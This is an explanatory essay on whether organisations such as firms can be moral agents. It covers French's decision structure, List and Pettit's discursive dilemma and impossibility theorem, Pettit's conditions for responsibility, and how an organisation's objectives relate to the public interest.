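# Whether organisations can be moral agents, and how their objectives relate to the public interest

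## What is being asked when an organisation is called a moral agent?

Organisations, such as firms, ministries, universities, churches and states, are groups with roles and decision procedures that persist while their members come and go. They sign contracts, run hospitals, wage wars and spill oil, and people praise and blame them for it much as they praise and blame each other. Philosophers and lawyers have long disputed whether the organisation itself ever deserves that praise or blame. Some hold that a company can do wrong and owe an apology. Others hold that "the company" is a convenient name for certain directors, managers and engineers, and that only they can be guilty. Economists and political theorists have a related dispute about what organisations pursue, and about when a firm's pursuit of profit or a state's pursuit of security benefits the public.

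The argument about moral status took its modern form in the 1970s. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), an essay written mainly to defend the pursuit of profit, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that "only people can have responsibilities". In 1979 the philosopher Peter French published a paper arguing that corporations are moral persons. Business ethicists have disagreed about it ever since, and Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues find no consensus in the later literature in *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*.

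### Agents, optimisers, patients and legal persons

People in this debate use "agent" and "person" to mean several different things, and an organisation could be one of them without being the others.

The least demanding kind of agent is an intentional agent. The philosopher Christian List sets three conditions for it in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An intentional agent must have states that represent how the world is, which function as beliefs, and states that represent how it would like the world to be, which function as desires or goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. For example, List meets these conditions when he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

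Agency in this sense does not require a brain or much intelligence. Philip Pettit, List's co-author on the theory of group agency, imagines a robot that moves around a tabletop with small cylinders on it. Whenever its cameras register a cylinder on its side, the robot goes over and stands it up. It has one goal, a few beliefs about where cylinders are lying, and a pair of arms, which is enough to make it an agent.

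Pettit's robot follows a simple rule. A more elaborate robot might compare many possible sequences of moves and choose the one that leaves the most cylinders standing. This robot would have an objective function, which is a rule that scores each possible outcome, in this case by the number of upright cylinders. It would also be an optimiser, a system that searches its options for the one with the highest score. People who describe firms as profit-maximisers mean that firms work roughly like the elaborate robot, with profit in place of upright cylinders.

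Neither robot is a moral agent. On List's definition, a moral agent must be able to judge its own choices right or wrong, permissible or impermissible, and respond appropriately to those judgements. The robot that knocks a cylinder onto the floor has failed at its task, but it had no view about whether it ought to be doing the task. List also excludes non-human animals. For particular choices, he adds that the agent must have had reasonable access to the information the judgement required, and control over what it did. A brainwashed person may lack that access and so not bear full responsibility for what follows, but is still a moral agent.

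A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Most adult humans are both moral patients and moral agents, but a being can be one without being the other. The philosopher Jon Garthoff, whose work Mansell and colleagues present, ties moral standing to the ability to feel pleasure and pain, and obligation to the ability to think about reasons and act on them, so an infant has rights but no obligations. On Garthoff's account, a company has obligations because it has procedures for deliberating and acting as a group, but it lacks moral standing because it feels nothing. List reaches much the same view and accepts the odd-sounding consequence that the world may contain moral agents that do not matter in themselves. Other philosophers doubt that something without feelings could be a moral agent at all.

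A legal person is whatever the law allows to hold rights and duties, which is different from being a moral agent or a moral patient. A dog can suffer, so most people would count it a moral patient, yet most legal systems class it as property. A trading company can own a warehouse, hire staff and sue its suppliers, whatever its moral standing. On List's account, legislatures grant such powers because they are useful. A university could hardly do its work if it could not employ lecturers or own buildings, and that is reason enough to let it do so, whether or not the university matters for its own sake. A shell company that consists of an entry in a register and a bank account is also a legal person, though it is doubtful whether it has any beliefs or goals. The fact that courts treat companies as persons is therefore poor evidence about whether companies are moral agents.

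### Causing harm, answering for it and deserving blame

"Responsible", like "person", is ambiguous, and Pettit separates three senses. A dog may be responsible for soiling the carpet in the sense that it caused the mess. One can be angry with the dog, or frustrated that the training has not worked, but blaming it makes little sense. The parent of a seventeen-year-old may be responsible for what the teenager does in the sense of being accountable, which means having to answer for it and put it right even if the parent did nothing wrong. Only the third sense involves guilt. Someone is fit to be held responsible, in Pettit's phrase, if they are a proper candidate for blame when the deed was bad and for approval when it was good.

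He also distinguishes thinking someone responsible, in that last sense, from holding them responsible. A therapist may believe that a patient was fully to blame for an act but set the blame aside to understand why the patient did it. To hold the patient responsible, the therapist would have to take the position of someone who is owed at least an apology. Victims who take this position feel resentment, onlookers feel indignation, and wrongdoers who accept that they owe something feel guilt. Philosophers call these responses the reactive attitudes.

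Hardly anyone denies that a company's drilling caused the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, or that a company can be accountable for such a spill and have to pay for the damage. People disagree about whether the company is fit to be held responsible, which would justify indignation at the company itself and not just at some of the people in it. This is more than a disagreement about words when individual guilt seems too small for the harm, as many people thought it was after a ferry disaster in the English Channel in 1987.

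"Responsibility" also has a forward-looking sense, in which it means a duty and nothing need have gone wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent's responsibility for the care of a child. The "social responsibility of business" that Friedman attacked is also a duty of this kind. Blame presupposes that someone has failed to meet a duty, so if companies cannot have moral duties, they cannot be blamed for breaching them.

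### Four positions on organisations

Individualists treat statements about what a company did as a manner of speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* gives the examples that Costco treats its employees well and that BP harmed the environment. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez reads such sentences as metaphors or as shorthand for claims about certain people inside the firm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, he sees a corporation as a group of people connected by working relationships. When it does harm, each of them is to blame to the extent that he or she helped to make, carry out or oversee the policy behind it. Velasquez still lets the corporation itself pay where victims need compensation or where there is no individual to punish. In Pettit's terms, he holds the company accountable but denies that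 it is fit for blame. Michael Keeley, another individualist, applies the same reasoning to corporate goals. He argues that a firm is steered by a mixture of the overlapping goals of the people who have contracted with one another, and that it has no further intentions. Individualism faces a serious problem if a full description of the members leaves out something about the group that matters for explaining or judging what it did.

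The philosopher John Ladd thought that organisations calculate and can use the language of goals and strategies to guide action. He even allowed that moral considerations can enter their procedures, as limits on what they may do. But he compared organisations to a computer or a complex machine, and denied that following such limits amounts to morality. For Ladd, a fully moral agent has to construct its own values as part of developing a sense of self, and a bureaucracy only reflects the conventions around it. The entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the obvious objection to this demanding standard, that many people never construct their own values and are still answerable for what they do. If obeying norms and understanding how one's actions affect others is enough for moral agency, then Ladd had already granted that organisations have the necessary capacities. So Ladd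 and the defenders of corporate moral agency disagree more about what moral agency requires than about what organisations are like.

French is the best-known of those defenders. He based his case on the way a company's internal rules turn individuals' decisions into decisions of the company. The lecture notes *Corporate Moral Agency* quote his early claim that corporations have "whatever privileges, rights, and duties" people normally accord to moral persons. He later replaced "moral person" with "moral actor", a weaker claim, since a moral actor can have duties without having a person's claims on everyone else. Most of what makes corporate moral agency sound outrageous comes from the personhood claim he abandoned. Virginia Held, for instance, agrees with French that corporations have intentions that can't be reduced to the sum of their members' intentions, but she denies that they are persons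 or have a right to go on existing, and suggests that some of them may deserve a corporate death penalty.

A fourth group of writers asks instead which practice of blame works best. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen argued in 1986 that it is unhelpful to picture an organisation either as a person or as a collection of individuals, and that one can work out how law and morality should treat organisations without first settling what they are. Garrath Williams, another of the philosophers whom Mansell and colleagues discuss, points out that if less capable agents are less culpable, then a company with second-rate executives in a badly regulated industry is less culpable because its management could not see that better actions were open to it. Williams thinks this strange result comes from theorising about culpability in the abstract. He proposes to look at what people are doing when they hold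 one another responsible, which includes sharing out tasks and helping each other become able to perform them. Salviato argues in a doctoral thesis that corporations lack genuine agency, but that there are instrumental reasons to treat them as morally responsible.

List illustrates a weakness of this approach with the example of a hurricane that does enormous damage, with little human fault involved. Blaming the hurricane might be satisfying, but that would not make it morally responsible. Usefulness alone seems to be the wrong kind of reason for blame. It is also unclear whether blaming companies is useful. One could accept that companies are fit for blame and still think that blaming them adds nothing to what fines, civil suits and the punishment of individuals already achieve. Anyone who judges the practice by its results has to take that possibility seriously.

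### The public interest

An organisation can pursue its goals effectively and still leave other people worse off. One common way this happens is through what economists call an externality, which is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who have no part in it and that prices do not reflect. For example, a dye works empties its vats into a river, and the fishermen downstream lose their catch. If the managers judge every option only by the firm's own accounts, they will not count the lost fish, however carefully they search for the best plan. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard.

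Saying that the dye works acts against the public interest means that it acts against what is good for the members of a society taken together. Theories differ on how to determine that good, and three readings are common. Suppose a town of 1,000 people is considering a bypass. It would be worth £100 each to 900 residents and would cost the other 100, who live along the route, £500 each.

If the public interest is the sum of individual interests, the bypass serves it, because the gains come to £90,000 and the losses to £50,000. If it consists of the interests that everyone shares, the bypass does not serve it, because 100 people would be better off without the road. Compensation would change that. If the 900 winners between them paid £600 to each household on the route, counting one resident per household, everyone would benefit, the winners by about £33 each. If the public interest is whatever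 a fair procedure selects, the town has to hold its inquiry and vote, because the figures alone do not give the answer.

All three have well-known difficulties. Adding up interests requires a common measure of gains and losses across different people, and allows a majority's small benefits to outweigh the ruin of a few. Shared interests are hard to find on any question that people fight over. A procedural reading needs a separate account of fairness, and it rules out the possibility that a fair vote got the public interest wrong. Much depends on what counts as fair, because a dictator's decree is also a procedure. Friedman wrote that in a market there are no social values beyond those that individuals share, but that in politics the individual must serve a more general interest, "whether that be determined by church or a dictator or a majority".

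Whether an organisation is a moral agent and whether it serves the public are separate questions. Moral agents often act badly, since they can recognise a moral reason and still ignore it. An optimiser with no moral capacity may do a great deal of good, as a bakery might if the only way to raise its profits were to sell better bread for less. A view on one question also doesn't commit anybody to a view on the other. Friedman's defence of profit depends largely on whose money an executive is entitled to spend, and a person who thinks that companies are moral agents could accept it. David Ciepley, also in the collection that Mansell and colleagues edited, argues that corporations should provide public benefits because governments have given them valuable privileges such as limited liability. His argument would hold even for a company that, like the tabletop robot, had no conscience.

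The questions are connected, however, when it comes to remedies. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* points out that business ethics is most needed where doing the right thing does not pay. If the dye works is a moral agent, the fishermen can put their case to it as a company and expect it to weigh the wrong it is doing them. If it is only an optimiser, they will have to persuade individuals inside it, or get someone to change the prices, the penalties or the objective.

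## Can a group have beliefs and goals of its own?

A company can weigh a moral reason only if it can have beliefs and goals. On the simplest individualist account, the dye works believes its waste is harmless if the directors, or most of the staff, believe it. Defenders of group agency have tried to show that even a full description of what each person in the firm believes and wants would leave something out.

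### French's decision structure

Peter French looked for the missing element in a company's rules for making decisions. Any sizeable company has an organisation chart, which sets out the posts, who reports to whom and what each post-holder may decide. It also has rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. Some are procedural, such as a requirement that five of the nine directors approve any large purchase. Others are policies that fix which aims and reasons count as the company's. French called the chart and these rules together the corporate internal decision structure.

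Suppose the board of the dye works votes to buy some land upstream. One director votes for the purchase to please the chairman, another because she is tired of discussing it, and the rest for other private reasons. But the proposal rests on the company's established policy of securing clean water. On French's view, the company bought the land intentionally, and its reason was clean water, even if no director cared about that. If the same directors had agreed on the purchase over dinner, without a meeting or a vote, the company would not have made a decision.

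It is less clear whether such a structure produces real intentions or only a way of talking as if there were some. The rules of chess determine when a bishop has captured a pawn, but nobody infers from them that the bishop intended to capture it. Even a shell company may have this kind of structure, with two posts on a chart and a file of minutes. French's structure explains how people attribute a decision to a company, but we need a further reason to think that the attribution is true. List finds one in the social sciences.

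### The argument from explanation

List argues from two premises:

1. Making sense of the behaviour of certain organised groups requires ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If explaining what a thing does requires ascribing some property to it, there is a provisional justification for believing that it has that property.

It follows that there is a provisional justification for believing that these groups are intentional agents.

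In support of premise 1, List notes that economists analyse firms with standard models of rational choice. He thinks a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested, calculating agent better than any human does. Scholars of international relations have likewise modelled the Cold War as a game between two rational players, the United States and the Soviet Union. Talk of group goals is therefore common and convenient in social science, but it is harder to show that it is indispensable. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, compares this to physics. Physicists often use the laws of thermodynamics because they are simpler than statistical mechanics, although the behaviour of individual particles accounts for everything those laws describe. She sees no reason in principle why researchers could not describe what groups do in terms of their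 members, however complicated the description became.

The best case for premise 1 is that such a description would miss what the organisation would have done had circumstances been different. Suppose the dye works moves production to the coast to save on freight. A historian could record every memo and conversation that led to the move, but could not tell from that record alone that the move would have gone ahead if the finance director had resigned halfway through, because any successor would have faced the same targets and freight bills. Someone who knows that the firm wants to cut its costs can work this out, and can often predict what it will do next without knowing who works there. But in a workshop where every decision depends on the owner's whims, describing the firm's goals would add nothing to a description of the owner. The premise is plausible for some organisations and false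 of others, which fits List's own view that it is partly an empirical claim.

Premise 2 comes from the naturalistic ontological attitude, the view that we should consult the best scientific theories of a domain to find out what is real in it. People believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because physicists need them to explain what they observe. List calls this justification provisional because scientists revise their theories, and because there may be special reasons to distrust a particular theory, such as that it uses descriptions scientists do not take literally. Such descriptions are common. Astronomers treat planets as points without size, and demographers write about an average household with 2.3 members. An economist might regard the firm with a single goal as the same kind of simplification.

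List accepts that useful predictions are not enough to make something an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, by contrast, held that a thing is an agent if people can usefully and extensively predict its behaviour by treating it as one. For List, successful prediction is only evidence that the thing has states that function as beliefs and goals. The argument from explanation therefore leaves open how a group could come to have such states.

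Spiegel also objects that a level of description can be useful without anything further existing at that level. But her example from physics is compatible with groups having goals. The temperature of a gas consists in the motion of its molecules, and the gas still has a temperature. Likewise, a company still has goals if those goals consist in what its members do under its rules. Her comparison casts doubt on the stronger claim that a company's goals are something more than what its members think and do. The usefulness of group goals in explanations cannot establish that claim, and the main argument for it comes from a puzzle about voting.

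Even if the argument from explanation works, it covers only some groups. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, because nobody explains anything by attributing a common goal to them. List also excludes many groups whose members cooperate. Workers who strike together, or villagers who jointly provide some public good, may share an intention and achieve something none of them could alone, but the agents are still the individuals. The trade union that called the strike has a better claim, since it has officers, a rule book and policies that outlast any one dispute. Bitter disagreement among its members about those policies does not count against the union's agency, as long as explaining what it does still requires ascribing aims to the union as a whole.

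### Three employees and a pay rise

The voting puzzle appears in List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). In a hypothetical example, a small company belongs to its three employees, Amir, Beth and Colin. They must decide whether to give up a pay rise so that the company can buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if, and only if, the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. After discussion, they hold the following views.

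| | Is the danger serious? | Is the guard effective? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Beth | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colin | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (3–0) |

Each employee is consistent. Amir doubts that the guard would work, Beth doubts that there is much danger, and Colin does not think the loss is bearable, so each has a good reason to vote against the sacrifice. But if the group adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that the danger is serious, the guard effective and the loss bearable. It has agreed that those three conditions are enough for giving up the pay rise, yet it also holds that it should keep it. This problem, called the discursive dilemma, arises because a different pair of employees supports each premise and nobody supports all three.

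Legal scholars, among them Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, had noticed the same problem in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and a third finds both. Two of the three judges accept that there was a valid contract and two accept that there was a breach, but only one thinks the defendant is liable. He therefore wins if the judges vote on the outcome but loses if they vote on each issue separately.

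The votes need not take place on the same day. List and Pettit describe a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to cut other spending. If a majority then votes to protect other spending, the party will have made promises that it cannot all keep.

### The impossibility theorem

A group might hope to avoid the dilemma by replacing majority voting with a better procedure. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can do so while meeting three conditions that majority voting meets, at least when the number of voters is odd:

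- Universal domain: the procedure accepts every combination of views that the members could hold, provided that each member's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference to the result which member holds which set of views.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

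The theorem requires both the group's judgements and each member's to be rational, meaning complete, consistent and deductively closed. Complete judgements include, for every proposition under discussion, either the proposition or its negation. Consistent judgements never include both. Deductively closed judgements include every proposition under discussion that follows from those already included. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, together with their conjunction, "P and Q", and the negation of that conjunction. For such a group, no procedure that satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always produces rational group judgements.

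The proof begins with anonymity and systematicity, which together imply that only the number of supporters matters. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must therefore accept both or neither. Suppose one of three people accepts both P and Q, the second accepts P but not Q, and the third accepts Q but not P. The second and third therefore reject "P and Q". P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", even though it does not accept P, which follows from "P and Q".

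For larger odd numbers, List adds pairs of members who keep the three totals equal. With an even number, he constructs a case in which "P and Q" has exactly as many supporters as its negation, so the group must either accept both, which is inconsistent, or accept neither, which leaves its judgments incomplete. List and Pettit compare the result with Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about combining preferences.

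The theorem implies that any way of avoiding the dilemma gives up one of the theorem's conditions. It does not imply that groups are usually irrational, since a procedure may run into trouble only with certain combinations of views. Members could try to bring their views closer together. If they can stand in a line so that the supporters of each proposition are all on one side and its opponents all on the other, the dilemma does not arise. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, and that person is consistent. But this gives up universal domain, because it does not work when members' views cannot be ordered in this way. Members could instead give up anonymity by letting one person settle the group's judgements, as companies to some extent do with their directors.

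Requiring very large majorities would also keep the group's answers consistent. If there are four questions, and the group accepts an answer only when more than three-quarters of its members support it, at least one member must agree with every accepted answer, so the answers must fit together. But this rule can leave questions unanswered. In the pay case it would require unanimity, so the company would reject the sacrifice and take no view on the danger, the guard or the loss. A group that needed so much agreement for everything would rarely get anything done.

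### A judgement that no member shares

Premise-based voting escapes the theorem by dropping systematicity. The employees vote only on the danger, the guard and the loss, and the conclusion follows from those votes. All three premises pass by two votes to one, so the company gives up the pay rise. The procedure accepts any combination of views and gives each employee the same weight, but it doesn't treat all propositions alike, as systematicity requires. The company accepts "the guard is effective" because two employees do, yet it also accepts "we should give up the pay rise", which no employee accepts.

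An outsider also could not work out the company's judgement about the pay rise by asking the employees only about the pay rise. Suppose all three had voted against the sacrifice because they all thought the danger trivial. Their votes on the pay rise would have been the same, but the company would have kept it. Philosophers say that one set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. The company's judgements supervene on all the employees' judgements taken together, but its judgement about the pay rise does not supervene on their judgements about the pay rise alone.

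In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group that professes purposes will face the dilemma, and is bound to resolve it by imposing the discipline of reason on the group as a whole rather than on each member. A company that acted on inconsistent judgements would defeat itself, because the employees cannot both pay for the guard and keep the money. Pettit regards groups that impose this discipline as intentional subjects in their own right. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit write that such a group has to develop "a mind of its own".

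The pay case refutes the simple individualist account, on which a company believes whatever most of its members believe. It is also a problem for Michael Keeley's idea that a firm's goals are a mixture of its members' overlapping goals, because giving up the pay rise is nobody's goal. But Pettit's conclusion does not follow for every group. If one person settles the group's judgements, or if members always agree with the person in the middle, then one person holds every view that the group holds. According to Townsend's *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013), Pettit himself regards group agency as redundant when a group merely authorises some of its members to speak for it, since one can express everything about that agency by describing individuals. The argument for a group mind is strongest for organisations that have to reach a decision even though many people have a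 say and their views differ widely.

An individualist can also fall back on the more careful position that the company's judgement is nothing more than the employees' votes on the premises, together with their shared acceptance of the rule that the premises decide, which each of them intends to follow. This position is compatible with everything in the table. It is also close to French's, because the rule it relies on belongs to what he called the decision structure.

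Premise-based voting also has a practical weakness, because there is no independent way to tell which propositions should count as premises. Someone who is certain that the employees cannot afford to give up the pay rise might reason backwards that one of the premises must be false. A person can do this whenever their beliefs imply something incredible, but a group that always follows its premises cannot. Pettit therefore favours what he calls a straw vote. The employees vote provisionally on every question, notice that the results conflict, and then vote on which of them to revise. They might keep the pay rise and withdraw the judgement that the loss is bearable. Even this can fail, because with three or more possible revisions, majorities may prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

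### How anyone knows what a group intends

List and Pettit went on to claim that a group's attitudes are sometimes not a systematic function of its members' attitudes. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, reconstructs their argument as follows. The rules that groups actually use cannot guarantee that a group's intentions will always fit its beliefs. Yet people identify intentions in groups, and List and Pettit hold that these intentions are rational, so some of them must arise in a way that no rule captures. Flanagan replies that this argument needs an unstated premise, that people can identify a group's intention without knowing the rule that produced it, and he argues that they cannot.

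His reason is that groups cannot speak for themselves. People can learn what a prime minister intends by asking her, or a spokesman who has asked her, without knowing anything about her brain. A company's spokesman has no such person to ask, so he has to find out how the directors voted and which rule turns their votes into the company's decision. If every group intention that people can identify comes from a rule, and the rules do not guarantee rationality, then some group intentions are not fully rational.

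Flanagan cites courts as evidence. People identify a court's decision by how the judges voted on the outcome, even when the judges' published reasons show that majorities held views that do not fit that outcome. In a dissent from the United States Supreme Court's 1949 decision in *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer*, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result", yet people still say that the Court decided the case. Flanagan therefore proposes a lower standard of rationality for groups, under which their preferences must not form a cycle but their intentions need not fit their beliefs.

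The chapter *How to tell if a group is an agent* suggests a reply by basing the case for a group's agency on evidence of how it interacts with others, especially its ability to make contracts and commitments. A supplier who has dealt with the dye works for years may know from its orders, payments and letters that it intends to renew a contract, without knowing how its board votes. Flanagan denies that groups can behave on their own behalf, but that is close to assuming that there are no group agents. His stronger point is that conduct alone seldom reveals anything as precise as a decision to offer a particular contract. To learn of such a decision, the supplier would probably have to rely on a letter from someone the company has authorised to write it, and therefore on the company's rules.

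Flanagan and List disagree less than they first appear to, because they use different tests for whether a group's attitudes reduce to its members' attitudes. Flanagan calls a group's attitudes reducible if some rule links them to the members' attitudes. List calls them irreducible if the link does not hold question by question, so one company's attitudes can be reducible in Flanagan's sense and irreducible in List's. Premise-based voting is a rule of the kind Flanagan describes, so he can accept that the three employees' company has a judgement that none of them shares. His argument is a stronger objection to the idea that groups are as rational as people. That could affect whether groups can be morally responsible, because Pettit's conditions for moral responsibility include an ability to judge reasons.

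### Who sets up the procedure?

Townsend raises a different worry, that Pettit's account is circular. He imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two programmes, *Game of Thrones* and *Mad Men*. One viewer would drop *Game of Thrones*, another would drop *Mad Men*, and the third would keep both. A majority therefore wants diving to replace one of the programmes, but a majority also wants to keep each programme. These views conflict as the employees' do, but nobody would call the viewers irrational, because they are three people with different tastes. If the employees' conflict is a problem only because they already form a single agent, the discursive dilemma cannot explain how they came to form one.

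Pettit can answer that the employees, unlike the viewers, share a purpose. Each intends that they promote it together, and each intends to do their part because the others have similar intentions, as they all know. Philosophers call this a joint intention, and it consists entirely of individuals' attitudes. Even before any group agent exists, three owners who want their company to survive have reason to avoid contradictory decisions.

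Townsend accepts this much, but he thinks the account fails when the members adopt a procedure for making the group rational. He thinks that members who follow the procedure stop acting as independent agents and become parts of the group's decision-making, and he doubts that people can intend this as an action of their own. He sees the straw vote as a further problem for Pettit, because it requires reflection on the group's judgements as a whole, and the group itself would have to do the reflecting. Townsend also mentions a possible regress, since somebody has to decide which questions count as premises. If only a rational group can decide that, the procedure cannot be what makes the group rational.

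The regress is the easiest of these to stop, since the founders of a company can agree on its first rules as individuals. Townsend's claim about intention also seems too strong. When the owners of two firms sign an arbitration agreement, they intend to abide by a ruling that they may think mistaken, and each of them signs as an individual. Employees could adopt premise-based voting in the same way. The straw vote is harder to explain away, but a group agent need not appear all at once. Townsend allows that treating people as trustworthy can help to make them so. Similarly, three people might begin by reconciling their votes as individuals and find, after years of minutes, precedents and dealings with outsiders, that the company has commitments that none of them would now choose. Townsend tentatively proposes that becoming a group agent depends partly on recognition by others outside the group.

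### Spiegel's doubts

Spiegel would object even to a procedure that arose without circularity. When a vote produces inconsistent results, she argues, one can either conclude that the members have failed to form a group view or adjust the voting rule until they can accept its results. In her opinion, List and Pettit instead postulate a group mind and then describe it as supervening on the members. She also does not accept their comparison with the way a mind depends on a brain, because there are independent indications that individual minds exist and she sees none for group minds.

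Spiegel's alternative draws on the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, who studies how human cooperation evolved. Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys coordinate their movements, but each tries to catch the prey for itself, and afterwards they grab what they can. On Tomasello's account, early humans came to hunt with a common goal, and each hunter understood his partner's role as well as his own. Spiegel concludes that a group consists of individuals who have synchronised their intentions. They must all share at least the intention to belong to the group, and the group's other properties result from combining its members' intentions.

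She is right that the theorem cannot show that anything exists, because it is mathematics about ways of combining judgements and would be true even if no group had ever acted. But List's definition of an intentional agent requires states that function as beliefs and goals, and actions that follow from them, not a mind like the one people know from their own experience. Whether a group has such states depends on what happens after the vote. If Amir, Beth and Colin count the votes, ignore the result and take the pay rise, they have only counted votes. Suppose instead that the company orders the guard, holds wages down, tells its insurer about the decision and keeps to it the next year when Colin asks for his money back. A judgement that all three employees rejected then guides what the company does. That meets List's definition, although Spiegel could still describe the same events as three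 people keeping to an agreement.

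## Can an organisation judge and act on moral reasons?

Pettit's tabletop robot has beliefs and a goal, but nobody would blame it for knocking a cylinder onto the floor. Pettit sets three conditions an agent must meet to be fit to be held responsible for a particular choice. He models them on the catechisms' account of serious sin, which required grave matter, full knowledge of the guilt and full consent of the will.

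- Value relevance: the agent is autonomous and faces a choice between options that differ in being good or bad, right or wrong.
- Value judgement: the agent has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge the relative value of those options.
- Value sensitivity: the agent has enough control to choose on the basis of those judgements.

Pettit takes each condition to be necessary. A woman choosing between two brands of tea has no moral choice to make. If she serves a guest poisoned tea and could not have known it was poisoned, she lacks the evidence to judge what she is doing. Some people with brain injuries can apparently tell right from wrong but not act on the difference. Pettit also assumes the three conditions together are sufficient, so he does not ask whether a moral agent must be conscious or able to feel guilt.

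### A moral question on the agenda

Companies face choices that matter morally, such as whether to empty a dye works' vats into a river. The disputed part of the first condition is autonomy. Pettit thinks a group would lack autonomy if its view on each question followed from its members' views on it, and the discursive dilemma shows that a group cannot always form consistent views that way. He compares the group to a person who consults several experts. She will usually accept what most of them think, but their majority opinions may contradict one another, and then she has to decide which to reject. That makes her an independent centre of judgement. The comparison somewhat overstates the group's independence, because a group does not exist apart from its members as she does from her experts. Pettit also assumes that this kind of independence amounts to autonomy.

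A company could fail the condition even on his undemanding reading. Suppose the dye works is a subsidiary whose directors sign whatever the parent company sends them. The subsidiary formally makes morally important decisions, but the parent actually makes them and should be blamed for them.

For the second condition, Pettit contrasts people with dogs. A dog that hears a noise at the gate can, in effect, wonder whether dinner is coming, but Pettit doubts that it can consider a possible action and ask whether it would be a good one. People can, partly because language lets them put the possibility into a sentence and examine it. A company can draw on its members for this ability. It forms a judgement when somebody puts forward a proposition and the company endorses it by a vote or another agreed procedure. Since the members can understand moral propositions, they can put those forward too.

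At the dye works, a director might propose that the company accept that discharging untreated waste is wrong, even when the fine costs less than treatment. Engineers report on how the waste affects the fish, the fishermen send a letter, and the motion passes by six votes to three. The company has judged one of its options to be wrong. The board then tells the works manager to build a treatment plant, gives a compliance officer the power to stop production, and dismisses a manager who opens the sluice at night. The three directors who voted against the motion still have to approve the budget for the plant.

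If all six supporters had voted only to please the chairman, it would be hard to argue that the company had weighed a moral reason. To weigh one, the company needs a procedure that responds to the evidence, under which the motion would probably have failed if the engineers had found the waste harmless.

Pettit admits that his argument establishes only a remote ability. If a company's constitution restricted the board to financial questions, the members would have to change it before the company could make a moral judgement. He thinks that few groups restrict themselves like this, and that society would make a serious mistake by letting people incorporate under such a constitution. The second point is a good reason to forbid these constitutions, but it is not evidence that they are rare. Even without a written rule, a board can keep moral questions off its agenda if everyone knows that the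 chairman will not discuss them.

It would be perverse if a company could escape blame by never asking whether it was doing wrong. One answer is that its directors could have asked, so the company's ignorance is its own fault. Pettit also describes a way of holding someone responsible that does not require them to be fully fit for blame. For example, parents may let their teenage son hold a party and tell him they will hold him responsible for any damage his friends do, although they doubt he can control his friends yet. They hope that treating him as responsible will help him become so, and Pettit thinks the same may be true of some groups.

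Some philosophers rely more on how a company deals with outsiders. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, argues that corporations are conversable agents, roughly agents that others can reason with and hold to their word, and that all such agents are fit to be held responsible. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *A Second-Personal Account of Corporate Moral Agency*, think much of the literature concentrates on whether a corporation can identify moral reasons for itself. They mainly require that it can recognise the authority relations between itself and other moral agents. A board that read the fishermen's letter only as a sign that they might sue would not meet this requirement. To meet it, the board would have to accept that the fishermen are entitled to demand that the dumping stop.

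### Who controls what a company does?

The third condition is the hardest for a group to meet, and the reason has been familiar since the Middle Ages. In 1246 Pope Innocent IV argued that nobody could excommunicate a corporate body, because it was only a fictional person. Thomas Aquinas agreed. If some of the members carry out a group's act, the fault is theirs, and if all of them do, the fault divides among them. Either way, no fault remains for the group. Pettit states the objection as an argument with three premises:

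1. Individuals perform everything that a group agent does.
2. Those individuals control what they do for the group, and can adjust it in the light of reasons.
3. A group and an individual cannot both have this kind of control over the same action.

It follows that the group never has such control. Pettit accepts the first two premises, so he has to reject the third. People give a company's orders as well as carry them out, so attributing the orders to the company only raises the same question about the people who give them. A comparison with bees does not help either, because employees know what they are doing and can refuse. A swarm might search for a nest as a unit while each bee reacts mechanically to chemical signals, in which case no bee would compete with the swarm for control.

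Pettit's solution starts from the example of a sealed flask of water heated until the glass breaks. One molecule causes the break by hitting the glass hard enough to start a crack. But the boiling also explains the break, because at that temperature some molecule was almost certain to hit the glass that hard. The temperature does not exert an extra force on any molecule. In Pettit's terms, the boiling "programs for" the break and the molecule implements the program.

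A company can program for an action by arranging for an employee to perform it and for others to step in if that employee fails. The company is then responsible for ensuring that the action happens, and the employee is responsible for performing it. Holding the company responsible does not excuse the employee, who could have refused.

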